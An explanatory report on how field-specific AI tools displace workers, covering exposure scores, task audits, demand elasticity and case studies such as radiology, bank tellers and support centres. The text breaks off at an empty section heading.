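# Job displacement from field-specific AI systems and how developers and communities help workers adapt

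## What field-specific AI is and how it can cost people work

A field-specific AI system is an AI tool built or sold for one kind of work, such as reading medical scans, translating documents, answering support calls or driving taxis. Displacement is the loss of work because a tool now does it. Field-specific tools do not always displace workers. Some occupations have hundreds of them and still train record numbers of newcomers. In others, employers have kept nearly all their existing workers but hired fewer beginners. Anyone planning for a tool (the company selling it, the employer buying it, a union, a town council) therefore has to judge its effect on a particular occupation before deciding what help is worth giving.

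### Tools built for one kind of work

According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, the branch of medicine that reads X-rays and other scans. They make up roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices. A typical model looks for one kind of abnormality in one kind of image. A few are allowed to work without a doctor reading the image, including IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes.

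In other fields, the tool more often assists the worker. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. GitHub Copilot suggests lines of code as programmers type. In one large call centre, an assistant suggested replies to support agents. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, 2026), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reviews trials of these tools, and the effects vary a lot. Programmers with Copilot finished their task 56% faster. The support agents' productivity rose 15% overall and about 30% among novices, but the most skilled agents did not become more productive and the quality of their replies fell slightly. Scribes saved doctors only a little time, and doctors still had to check the notes for mistakes.

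A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of work. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write, translate, program and answer questions about law or medicine. Many field-specific products now run on one of these models. Copilot and the call-centre assistant both used versions of OpenAI's GPT when economists studied them. Such a product is field-specific because of everything its developer puts around the model, such as the records it can read, the software it sits inside and the checks it has to pass before a customer will buy it. A hospital can still assess a scribe that runs on a general-purpose model as a scribe. But the developer can swap in a stronger model without changing anything the doctor sees, so an assessment of what the tool can do quickly becomes outdated. The same model also goes into products for other fields, which is the most serious challenge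 to the idea that the effects stay within one field.

### The forms that displacement takes

Dismissals get the most news coverage. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, counts the cuts that employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 75,321 for November 2026, the highest November figure since 2022. Companies attributed 28% of those cuts, or about 21,000, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Over the first eleven months of the year, announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, but more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been very large the year before.

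Employers make these attributions themselves and have reasons to slant them. According to a review of the research for Brookings, a Washington research institute, a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The SIEPR researchers note that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and unfilled posts.

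Leaving posts unfilled mainly affects entrants, the people who would have joined an occupation, rather than incumbents, who already work in it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the US payroll company ADP to follow both groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most AI-exposed occupations and grew about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, though economists dispute how much of it AI caused.

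Entrants who do find work can still end up earning less. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college major was to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment was down 5 percentage points and earnings were down 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. These graduates get no layoff notice or severance, and most will never know which job they missed.

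AI can reduce workers' hours without eliminating their jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes a study by Dominski and Lee that matched occupations' exposure to US household survey data. Ten more points of exposure were associated with 0.31 fewer hours at the main job, or about 19 minutes, and a drop of 0.93 percentage points in the share of people working full time. That effect is small, and the evidence on hours is mixed. The Brookings review cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which exposure to AI lengthened working hours.

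When AI displaces freelancers, they get fewer commissions or are offered less for the same work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) report in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* that studies of online freelance markets generally find lower demand or lower earnings in highly automatable work such as writing and translation. Counts of dismissals leave out these losses because freelancers have no employer to dismiss them, and the unemployment rate leaves out most of them because a translator earning half their old income is still working.

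Some people lose no work but still end up with a worse job. The tool takes the easy or pleasant tasks, and the worker spends the day checking its output or handling only the difficult cases. This harm falls outside the definition of displacement above, but anyone planning help should count it. Jiang and colleagues found lower employee satisfaction alongside the longer hours. Employers are also rewriting jobs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and label those that generative AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, the posted jobs became less exposed on average. Employers' shift towards hiring for less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within the same kind of job accounted for 39.5%. These figures don't show whether the rewritten jobs are better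 or worse, because what an employer asks for in a posting may differ from what the worker does.

### Why exposure is not displacement

Most published lists of "jobs at risk from AI" are lists of exposure. Economists treat an occupation as a set of tasks, and exposure is the share of those tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by a team led from OpenAI. Lund and colleagues explain that the team counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By that rule, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had half or more.

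Suppose a paralegal's job consists of twenty tasks of equal length, and a drafting tool halves the time for ten of them. The job is 50% exposed, but the tool frees only a quarter of the week. The law firm could then employ fewer paralegals, take on more cases, lower its fees in the hope of attracting more clients, or give the paralegals work that the lawyers used to do. The exposure score is 50% in every case. The spread of exposure across tasks also matters. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) classes a role as a displacement role when its average exposure is high and varies little from task to task. When exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, there is room to rearrange the job.

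The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) ranks occupations against one another by their exposure to AI. The Bureau warns that the categories do not estimate worker replacement or how likely employers are to adopt AI. They also do not separate automation, where the tool does the task in the worker's place, from augmentation, where it helps the worker do it. The capability scores behind the categories assume AI as it stood no later than mid-2023. Most of the sources cover only language, not image or video generation, so they are a poor guide to a tool that reads scans.

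To measure exposure more realistically, researchers have looked at what people actually do with AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) distinguishes these observed-usage measures, which draw on records of conversations with systems such as Claude and Bing, from measures of what AI could do in theory. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) points out that usage records cover only the workers and tasks that remain. They would miss a support agent whose employer has replaced her with a chatbot, for example. Theoretical scores can vary with the AI model that assigns them. Lund and colleagues cite a team that applied the 2023 scoring rules using three newer models, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold.

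Radiology is an occupation exposed to AI, and in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". But in 2025 American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, according to Works in Progress, and the average radiologist earned $571,000, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

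Official projections show a similar split between occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects most of the changes from AI to occur in a few groups, including computing, media, law and business administration, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. It still projects 7% growth in computer and mathematical occupations over the decade to 2035, the trade site TechInformed reported. The bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists a projected fall of 5.3% for customer service representatives. The bureau expects total employment to grow by 3.5%.

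Exposure scores are still a reasonable way to decide which occupations to look at first, though they can't establish what will happen to any one of them. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) followed 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed, about 10 million jobs in all. Their employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. One of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, was growing fast; without it, employment in the group fell 1.6%, according to the Daily Herald.

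### Who can decide what

The developer is the company or institute that builds the tool or the model it runs on. Developers choose whether a tool drafts a reply or sends it, whether a person has to approve the result, and what the tool costs. They also hold the usage records that outsiders would need to see which tasks are moving from workers to the tool. Their customers decide how many people to employ.

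Employers decide whether to buy the tool, how fast to introduce it, whether to use the time it saves for more work or fewer staff, and whether to keep hiring beginners. Timing alone can make a difference. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, Blumenfeld reports. An employer that spreads cuts over several years can make some of them by not refilling jobs that people leave anyway, which is rarely possible when the cuts are due next month.

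"Community" here means both the members of an occupation, with their unions and professional bodies, and the people and institutions of a place. Unions can bargain over how an employer introduces a tool and who bears the cost. Professional bodies can set standards for its use and shape what newcomers learn. Colleges, job centres and councils can train people and put them in touch with employers, but they have little say over the tool and usually hear about it late.

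Governments write the rules and pay for most of the safety net. A regulator can decide, as the FDA did with IDx-DR, that a tool may work without a professional checking each result. Governments can also help measure job loss. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's Employment Development Department to track AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Claims come from people who had a job and lost it, so such a tracker will tend to miss graduates who were never hired and freelancers whose rates fell.

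### The claim at issue

People who expect the effects of these tools to be manageable usually think that job losses confined to one field are easier to handle than economy-wide automation, and that developers and communities can help the people affected. If one occupation shrinks while the others keep hiring, its workers have somewhere to go, and those who want to help know whom to help. Neither would be true if unemployment reached 20%, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned it could. Even a loss that is small for a country can be very large for a town, and disruption is especially hard to deal with when it is geographically concentrated, according to the Brookings review. The case for help from developers and communities depends on what they have tried and whether it worked.

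So far there has been no economy-wide upheaval. The SIEPR researchers found that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most AI-exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms in Census Bureau data report any effect of AI on their employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are concerned about young workers, but they see no widespread displacement either. The latest monthly figures look weak but not alarming. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while unemployment stood at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The evidence is less clear for young workers. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and the SIEPR researchers think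 AI may be part of the reason.

Assessing a particular tool starts with which tasks it takes over and what work it leaves. The next question is whether a cheaper service will attract enough new demand to keep people employed, and the record in translation and customer support can help to check that forecast. The assessment then turns to whether the tool actually caused the job losses, where they fall, and whether other employers can hire the people affected. The answers determine which help makes sense, including introducing the tool in a way that lets workers stay, negotiating terms, retraining workers, and deciding who pays.

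## Working out which tasks the tool takes and what work is left

The assessment begins with a list of the job's tasks. The US Labor Department publishes such lists in O*NET, a free database that breaks about 900 occupations into almost 18,000 tasks. These lists are generic, so people who do the job need to correct them. They know about work that no job description mentions, such as calling back a customer whose case another department has lost.

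The assessor next estimates how many hours each task takes in a normal week. Call logs, timesheets or a two-week diary are better guides than O*NET's importance ratings, because an important task may take ten minutes. The assessor then marks which tasks the tool does alone, which it speeds up and which it leaves untouched. A task counts as done alone only if nobody has to look at the result. These marks should come from a trial on ordinary cases from the employer's own files, because a sales demonstration will use cases that the tool handles well. Some tasks need splitting before they are marked. For example, a chatbot may deal with a forgotten password but fail on a disputed bill, though both are listed as "answer customer enquiries".

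### Turning the list into hours

With the marks in place, the saving is a short sum:

S = Σ (h × a × s) − c

S is the share of working hours that the tool saves. For each task, h is the share of hours the task takes now, a is the part of those hours the tool covers, and s is the fraction of time it saves on that part, which is 1 when the tool works alone. The last term, c, is the time people spend on new work the tool creates, mostly checking its output and fixing its mistakes. The paralegal's drafting tool in the previous section halved the time for half the job, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, or a quarter of the week.

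In an example that later sections will reuse, a support centre has 100 staff. They spend 40% of their hours on routine enquiries, such as password resets and delivery dates, and the rest on complaints, faults and disputed bills. The company installs a chatbot that resolves three quarters of the routine work without a person. This saves 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, or 30% of the hours, so 70 people can do the remaining work if customers get in touch as often as before.

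The figure of 70 people is right only if the chatbot takes over three quarters of the routine hours, but developers often quote the share of enquiries instead. If the enquiries it fails on take agents twice as long as the ones it settles would have, three quarters of the enquiries account for only 60% of the routine hours. The saving then falls to 24%, and the centre needs 76 people. If agents also spend 5% of the original hours sorting out the chatbot's wrong answers, the centre needs 81, and a manager who had already cut to 70 would be 11 people short.

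By the same calculation, the job also changes for the agents who stay. Routine work falls from 40 of every 100 hours to 10 of every 70, or about 14%, and agents spend the rest of their time on complaints, faults and billing disputes.

### The task-based model

The arithmetic above is a simple version of the task-based model of automation, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. In their model, making any product takes a range of tasks, and firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines. This displacement effect lowers the demand for labour and workers' share of income.

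Two other effects work against displacement. Automation makes the product cheaper to produce, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more people for the tasks that aren't automated. This is the productivity effect. Firms also invent new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. In the support centre, the displacement effect is the 30% of hours saved. The productivity effect would appear as a rise in enquiries, which the next section covers. Reinstatement would appear as new work, such as writing and correcting the articles the chatbot uses for its answers.

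A tool that costs only slightly less than workers displaces as many of them as a much better tool would, but it hardly lowers the price of the work, so it creates little new demand to hire anyone back. Economists call this "so-so" automation. An assessor should therefore ask for the tool's running cost as well as its success rate.

### Whether the remaining work needs more or less skill

Two occupations can lose the same number of hours of work and see opposite changes in employment and pay. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks, who record transactions and reconcile statements, and of inventory clerks, who check stock and work out prices. The number of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose, while the number of inventory clerks grew greatly and their pay fell.

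Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference by which tasks were automated. They assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. They also assume that tasks come in bundles, so whoever holds a job must do everything in it that the machine does not. The most demanding task left in the job therefore determines who can hold it.

Two predictions follow about an occupation's pay and employment relative to other occupations. If automation removes the inexpert tasks, workers concentrate on the hard ones and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay. Which tasks count as expert depends on the occupation, since proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but inexpert work for a professor.

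To test this without relying on anyone's opinion of a job, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions. Specialists use words that other people seldom meet and that cluster in one subject, such as "elasticity", which nearly always indicates economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about anything, so it is little evidence of the writer's trade. Autor and Thompson scored each word with an index of how common and how widely spread it is in 60,000 samples of school and college texts, in which "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". They then adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words familiar to ten-year-olds, so that plain words that are rare in print, such as "mop", would not count as expert. A task's score is the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

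The expertise measure tracks pay fairly well. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and about 36% more in 2018. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gaps were smaller, at about 15% in 1980 and 19% in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, because their official tasks are so vague ("prepare plans", "improve efficiency") that senior jobs look simple.

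Autor and Thompson then compared the government's task lists from 1977 and 2018. Because the two lists describe the same task in different words, they used a language model to turn each description into a set of coordinates and treated descriptions that lay close together as one task. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no near match in 2018. File clerks, for instance, no longer "operate keypunch to enter data on tabulating cards". Autor and Thompson linked these task changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations, which cover nearly all US jobs.

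Both predictions held on average. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18% rise in pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with a 5.1% fall in employment. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. An assessor therefore has to look at both how much work the tool removes and how hard that work was.

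The table shows four occupations between 1980 and 2018. The figures for the clerks come from Autor and Thompson's essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, and the rest from their lecture slides (2026), also called *Expertise*.

| Occupation | What automation took | Change in jobs | Change in hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Basic bookkeeping | −32% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | Comparing proofs with the original copy | −60% | +44% |
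| Inventory clerks | Stock records and price calculations | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Knowing the streets | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations | | +49% | +20% |

Taxi drivers are the best-known case. They "once relied on deep knowledge of local streets," Thompson said in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge. The number of drivers grew to about two and a half times its 2000 level by 2018, with most of the growth coming late in that period. Their pay rose over the whole period, but by less than other people's.

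The taxi case is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules for entering the trade changed along with the tool. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that drivers for Uber and similar companies needed no taxi medallion or chauffeur's licence and could use their own cars. Some of the new drivers would have entered the trade without navigation apps, and these figures don't show how many. Navigation apps also replaced drivers' knowledge of routes but not the driving itself. Robotaxis replace the driving too, and the section on where losses fall covers how that affects drivers' pay.

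Proofreading, by contrast, came to require more skill. The 1977 task list for proofreaders included placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board, a step digital publishing made unnecessary. The remaining work is closer to copy-editing and needs a better command of grammar and style. The decline of print probably eliminated some proofreading jobs too, so the 60% fall in employment is not all due to the higher skill requirements.

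Autor and Thompson tried to get closer to cause and effect by looking only at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. These made up 66% of the tasks removed and only 17% of those added. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if every routine task on the 1977 list had vanished, which does not depend on later events. Relative to other occupations, pay fell where this calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain.

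The employment result was less robust. Autor and Thompson found it only after excluding four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Their model assumes that every job includes some work machines cannot do. Telephone operators had very little such work, and an assessor who lists nothing substantial under "leaves untouched" has no reason to expect the remaining workers to be better-paid specialists.

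Even where the model applies, it predicts the direction of changes in pay and employment better than their size. The change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4% of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2% of the differences in job growth. Autor and Thompson also concede that employment of accounting clerks may have declined for the simpler reason that their productivity rose and firms did not need any more accounting. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes a further complication, in which generative AI pushes pay down by lowering the expertise needed to enter an occupation but pushes it up by raising productivity.

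For the support centre, the model predicts fewer, better-paid agents because the chatbot takes the easy enquiries. It would instead predict more agents on lower pay if the software drafted expert answers to the difficult questions and left agents to read them out, since almost anyone could then do the job after a day's training. Thompson told MIT Sloan that employers can often handle a shrinking, better-paid occupation by not replacing people who leave. Falling pay is harder to manage because it damages morale and makes recruitment difficult.

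The tasks a tool takes, and the work it leaves, can also change with its next version. Autor and Thompson suspect that AI help for support agents may be a brief stage on the way to full automation. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat either alone for a few years, until adding a human no longer helped. They see the reverse order in Amazon's warehouses, where software first took the thinking out of jobs and robots may now take over the lifting, leaving a smaller number of technical jobs.

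### Why people in the same job gain or lose

An average for an occupation can hide losses among the people in it. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) assume that people are good at different things, rather than ranking them on a single scale of expertise. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time. Only 2% of occupations had a category that took up more than half the working day.

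Next, Freund and Mann estimated people's skills from job histories in a US survey that has followed the same people since 1979. Suppose economists code and write, while software engineers only code. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write. Using these estimates, they simulated what happens when language models take over information processing.

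In a simulation, office and administrative workers whose strength was processing records left for their next-best occupation and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were good with customers or at coordinating other people stayed and earned more, because they could spend more of the day on what they did best. Newcomers whom the record-keeping had previously kept out gained the most. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people were now doing the work. These results indicate who is likely to be vulnerable, not how many people have already lost pay.

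If the support centre's employer chose the 70 by enquiries closed per hour, it would be choosing people for the work that the chatbot had just taken. The agents with the best figures under the old system may be the ones to worry about most, and they will need help first.

Seniority can divide an occupation in the same way. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson consider tools such as GitHub Copilot. Writing standard code is a chore for senior software engineers, so handing it to the tool leaves them more time for design, but it is the most expert work junior engineers do. Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for beginners but possibly more people entering the occupation, since someone with a good idea and little technical training could now build software.

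The hiring part of that prediction fits poorly with the fall in young workers' employment described in the previous section. Some new entrants may be older people, whom a comparison by age would miss. But there is little evidence so far that easier entry will make up for lost junior posts. An assessor should fill in the task list separately for beginners and experienced staff.

### What exposure scores add, and how they mislead

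A task audit takes time, so many organisations will use a published exposure score instead. Some scores average the ratings that human experts or AI models give to each O*NET task, and others draw on records of how people use AI. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, for example, analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot assistant and scored each occupation by how much of its work users did successfully with it.

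Ratings vary with the AI model that assigns them. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the three models behind the 3.6-fold gap in the previous section agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels for individual tasks. The paper's own scores are more consistent. Three models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.97, though one gave higher scores throughout. Rankings are therefore safer to use than the percentages.

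Their index estimates which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a training method that has a model attempt a task many times and rewards the successful attempts. The 44% of tasks that need a body score zero. Other tasks score higher if, for instance, software can check the result, a computer can simulate the setting cheaply and feedback comes quickly. An assessor can ask the same questions about every task marked "leaves untouched", because a task that scores high may not stay in that category for long. Proofreading has the second-highest score of 894 occupations, because AI can now learn the grammar and style work that made proofreaders scarcer and better paid.

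Tomei and Klein Teeselink warn that their index does not forecast net employment, which also depends on whether the wages saved would pay for building the training environment and how much demand grows when the work gets cheaper. A more basic problem with applying such scores to one workplace is that they describe an average version of the job, usually weight tasks by importance or not at all, and are the same whether AI takes the easy half of the work or the hard half.

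Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024, starting with the Copilot-based scores. Employment grew by 4.05%, or about 336,000 jobs, in the occupations where AI was most applicable, and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high scores identified the jobs at risk.

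An older forecast, by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, did a little better. In 2017 they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and put 47% of US jobs at high risk. Broady and colleagues found that employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations they could match and 6% in the moderate-risk ones. Low-risk occupations did better than either. Changes in individual occupations ranged from a 51% fall for telemarketers to a 131% rise for people working as models. Without models, the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6%.

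The comparison covers only 70 occupations, which Broady and colleagues took from the top and bottom of the Copilot ranking. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period studied and cut employment in the least AI-applicable occupations by 9.5% in a single year. The data also end in 2024, before companies could buy AI agents that finish long pieces of work by themselves, so the comparison does not settle how exposed occupations will fare from now on.

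Proofreaders and technical writers had the same AI applicability score, 0.38, and Frey and Osborne had given them similar probabilities of automation, 84% and 89%. But over five years, employment of proofreaders fell by 33%, while employment of technical writers rose by 9%.

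## Estimating whether demand will grow enough to keep people employed

Exposure scores also leave out customer demand. If a tool makes a service cheaper or faster, extra orders can keep staff busy, which is the productivity effect from the previous section. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual productivity gain from AI in real workplaces at 15–30%. With that gain, staff need 13–23% fewer hours for the same output, so customers would have to buy 15–30% more to keep everyone employed.

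### The demand formula

A short formula gives the size of the effect:

new employment / old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − θs)^(−ε)

Here s is the share of working hours that the tool saves across the whole job (S in the previous section). θ (theta) is labour's share of the cost of providing the service. ε (epsilon) is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

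The first bracket gives the hours that each enquiry, scan or report still needs. Saving a share s of the hours cuts the total cost by only θs, because the employer also has other costs, such as rent and equipment. The formula assumes that the tool is free and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by θs. The second bracket gives the resulting growth in sales.

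In the support centre from the previous section, a chatbot saves 30% of the hours of 100 agents. Suppose wages make up 60% of the centre's costs. The price of support then falls by 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers use about 10% more support, and the centre needs 77 agents rather than 70. Keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 1.8.

Economists often quote a lower threshold of 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) shows that rising productivity adds jobs to an industry when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1. That model treats wages as the only cost, so the price falls as fast as the hours of work per unit. When wages are only part of the cost, the price falls more slowly and the break-even elasticity is higher. For small savings it is roughly 1/θ, where θ is the wage share of costs, which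 gives 1.7 when wages are 60% of costs and 5 when they are 20%.

The forecast gets worse if the tool is expensive or the employer keeps some of the saving:

| Support centre with 100 agents | Agents needed if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 | ε needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot, whole saving passed on | 77 | 85 | 104 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot costs 10% of the centre's old budget | 73 | 76 | 83 | 4.3 |
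| Free chatbot, employer keeps half the saving | 73 | 77 | 85 | 3.8 |
| Free chatbot, employer keeps it all | 70 | 70 | 70 | None is enough |

A chatbot that cost as much as the wages it saved would also leave 70 agents employed, however elastic demand was. This is the "so-so" automation described in the previous section. Bessen's model relies on competition to force prices down, so an assessor should ask whether customers could easily switch to another company.

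The formula is hard to apply to customer support because callers seldom pay by the call. The company pays, and it could pass on the savings by lowering the price of its product. But support is usually a small part of a product's cost, so the price cut would lead to few extra sales. Customers might contact support more often if they didn't have to wait, but an elasticity near 1.8 still looks unlikely.

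The formula also assumes that new enquiries resemble the old ones. If a quick chatbot mostly attracts more requests for password resets, it will handle most of the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, therefore adds that cheaper work expands an occupation only when demand responds strongly to price and employers cannot easily replace the remaining workers with technology.

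*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) illustrates how much elasticity matters by simulating a labour market where firms can hire AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, although AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. At the lower elasticity, reduced hiring eliminated more jobs than dismissals did (13.0 against 8.6 per run).

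### Judging the elasticity

Nobody publishes an elasticity of demand for most services, and elasticities change over time. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills took on more workers. The part of the industry that wove broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition accounts for some of that fall, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

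The explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, people can't afford most uses, so each price cut brings in many buyers. Once people have nearly all the cloth they want, further price cuts increase sales only a little. Employment in the industry therefore rises for a while and then falls, even if productivity grows steadily.

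An assessor can look for the same signs in a service. Waiting lists, people who go without the service, and uses that customers rule out because of price or delay suggest that demand will grow. Demand has little room to grow when everyone who needs a service already gets it, as with password resets. Past price cuts can give a rough estimate of elasticity if little else changed at the time. It is safer to run the formula with both a low and a high elasticity, and to plan for job losses if the low one results in them.

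Bank tellers are a well-known case of a forecast that held and then failed. When cash machines spread in the United States in the 1980s, each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Total teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Fortune (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, cites Bessen's figures showing growth from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000.

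Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. (These figures imply fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010, so the sources count differently.) Banks closed branches as customers began to deposit cheques and transfer money by phone. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, found that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. Banking apps removed the need to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had taken over only one of the teller's tasks. Anyone forecasting demand therefore needs to say how many years the forecast covers and which later technology would make it wrong.

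### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 Hinton told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and now expected radiologists to work more efficiently with AI.

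The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the decade since, according to Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average income rose 48% from 2015 to reach $520,000 in 2025, according to Works in Progress, while the survey behind the $571,000 mentioned earlier shows a 9% rise in a single year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

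Radiologists' caseloads also grew, rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Much of that growth was unrelated to AI. The population is ageing, and older people have scans at least twice as often as others. Emergency doctors order scans to save time and protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One, a reporting project at the City University of New York. More Americans have health insurance than before.

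Lower prices probably contributed little, because insurers pay for most scans and a radiologist's time is a small part of the cost of care. Radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie article by a physician at an imaging company. Their share of the cost of a scan must be higher, but even if it were 20%, saving some of their time with AI would hardly change the price.

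The formula leaves out growth that would have happened anyway, so an assessor has to multiply the result by that growth factor. In the support centre, where 77 agents remain at an elasticity of 0.5, unrelated growth of about 29% in enquiries would bring employment back to 100. Crediting this recovery to the chatbot's low price would be a mistake, because the growth could stop without any change to the chatbot.

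Demand for medical imaging grew after an earlier technology made radiologists faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, Works in Progress reports. The typical wait for an X-ray report after an emergency department visit fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors began ordering scans that had been too slow to be useful, such as whole-body CT for injured patients. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

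The 60% increase would more than offset the productivity gain for X-rays, but it would offset the near-doubling for CT only if CT use grew faster than average. The comparison is rough because the figures come from one Canadian hospital and from American insurance data, but the productivity gains were large and demand did grow. A doctor still had to read every image, so machines could not take over the extra scans.

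The extra scans also created work for radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. According to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Jones works for a hospital system that is trying to recruit them. An assessor who counts only the occupation that uses the tool will miss this kind of growth in related occupations.

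### How much time the tools save

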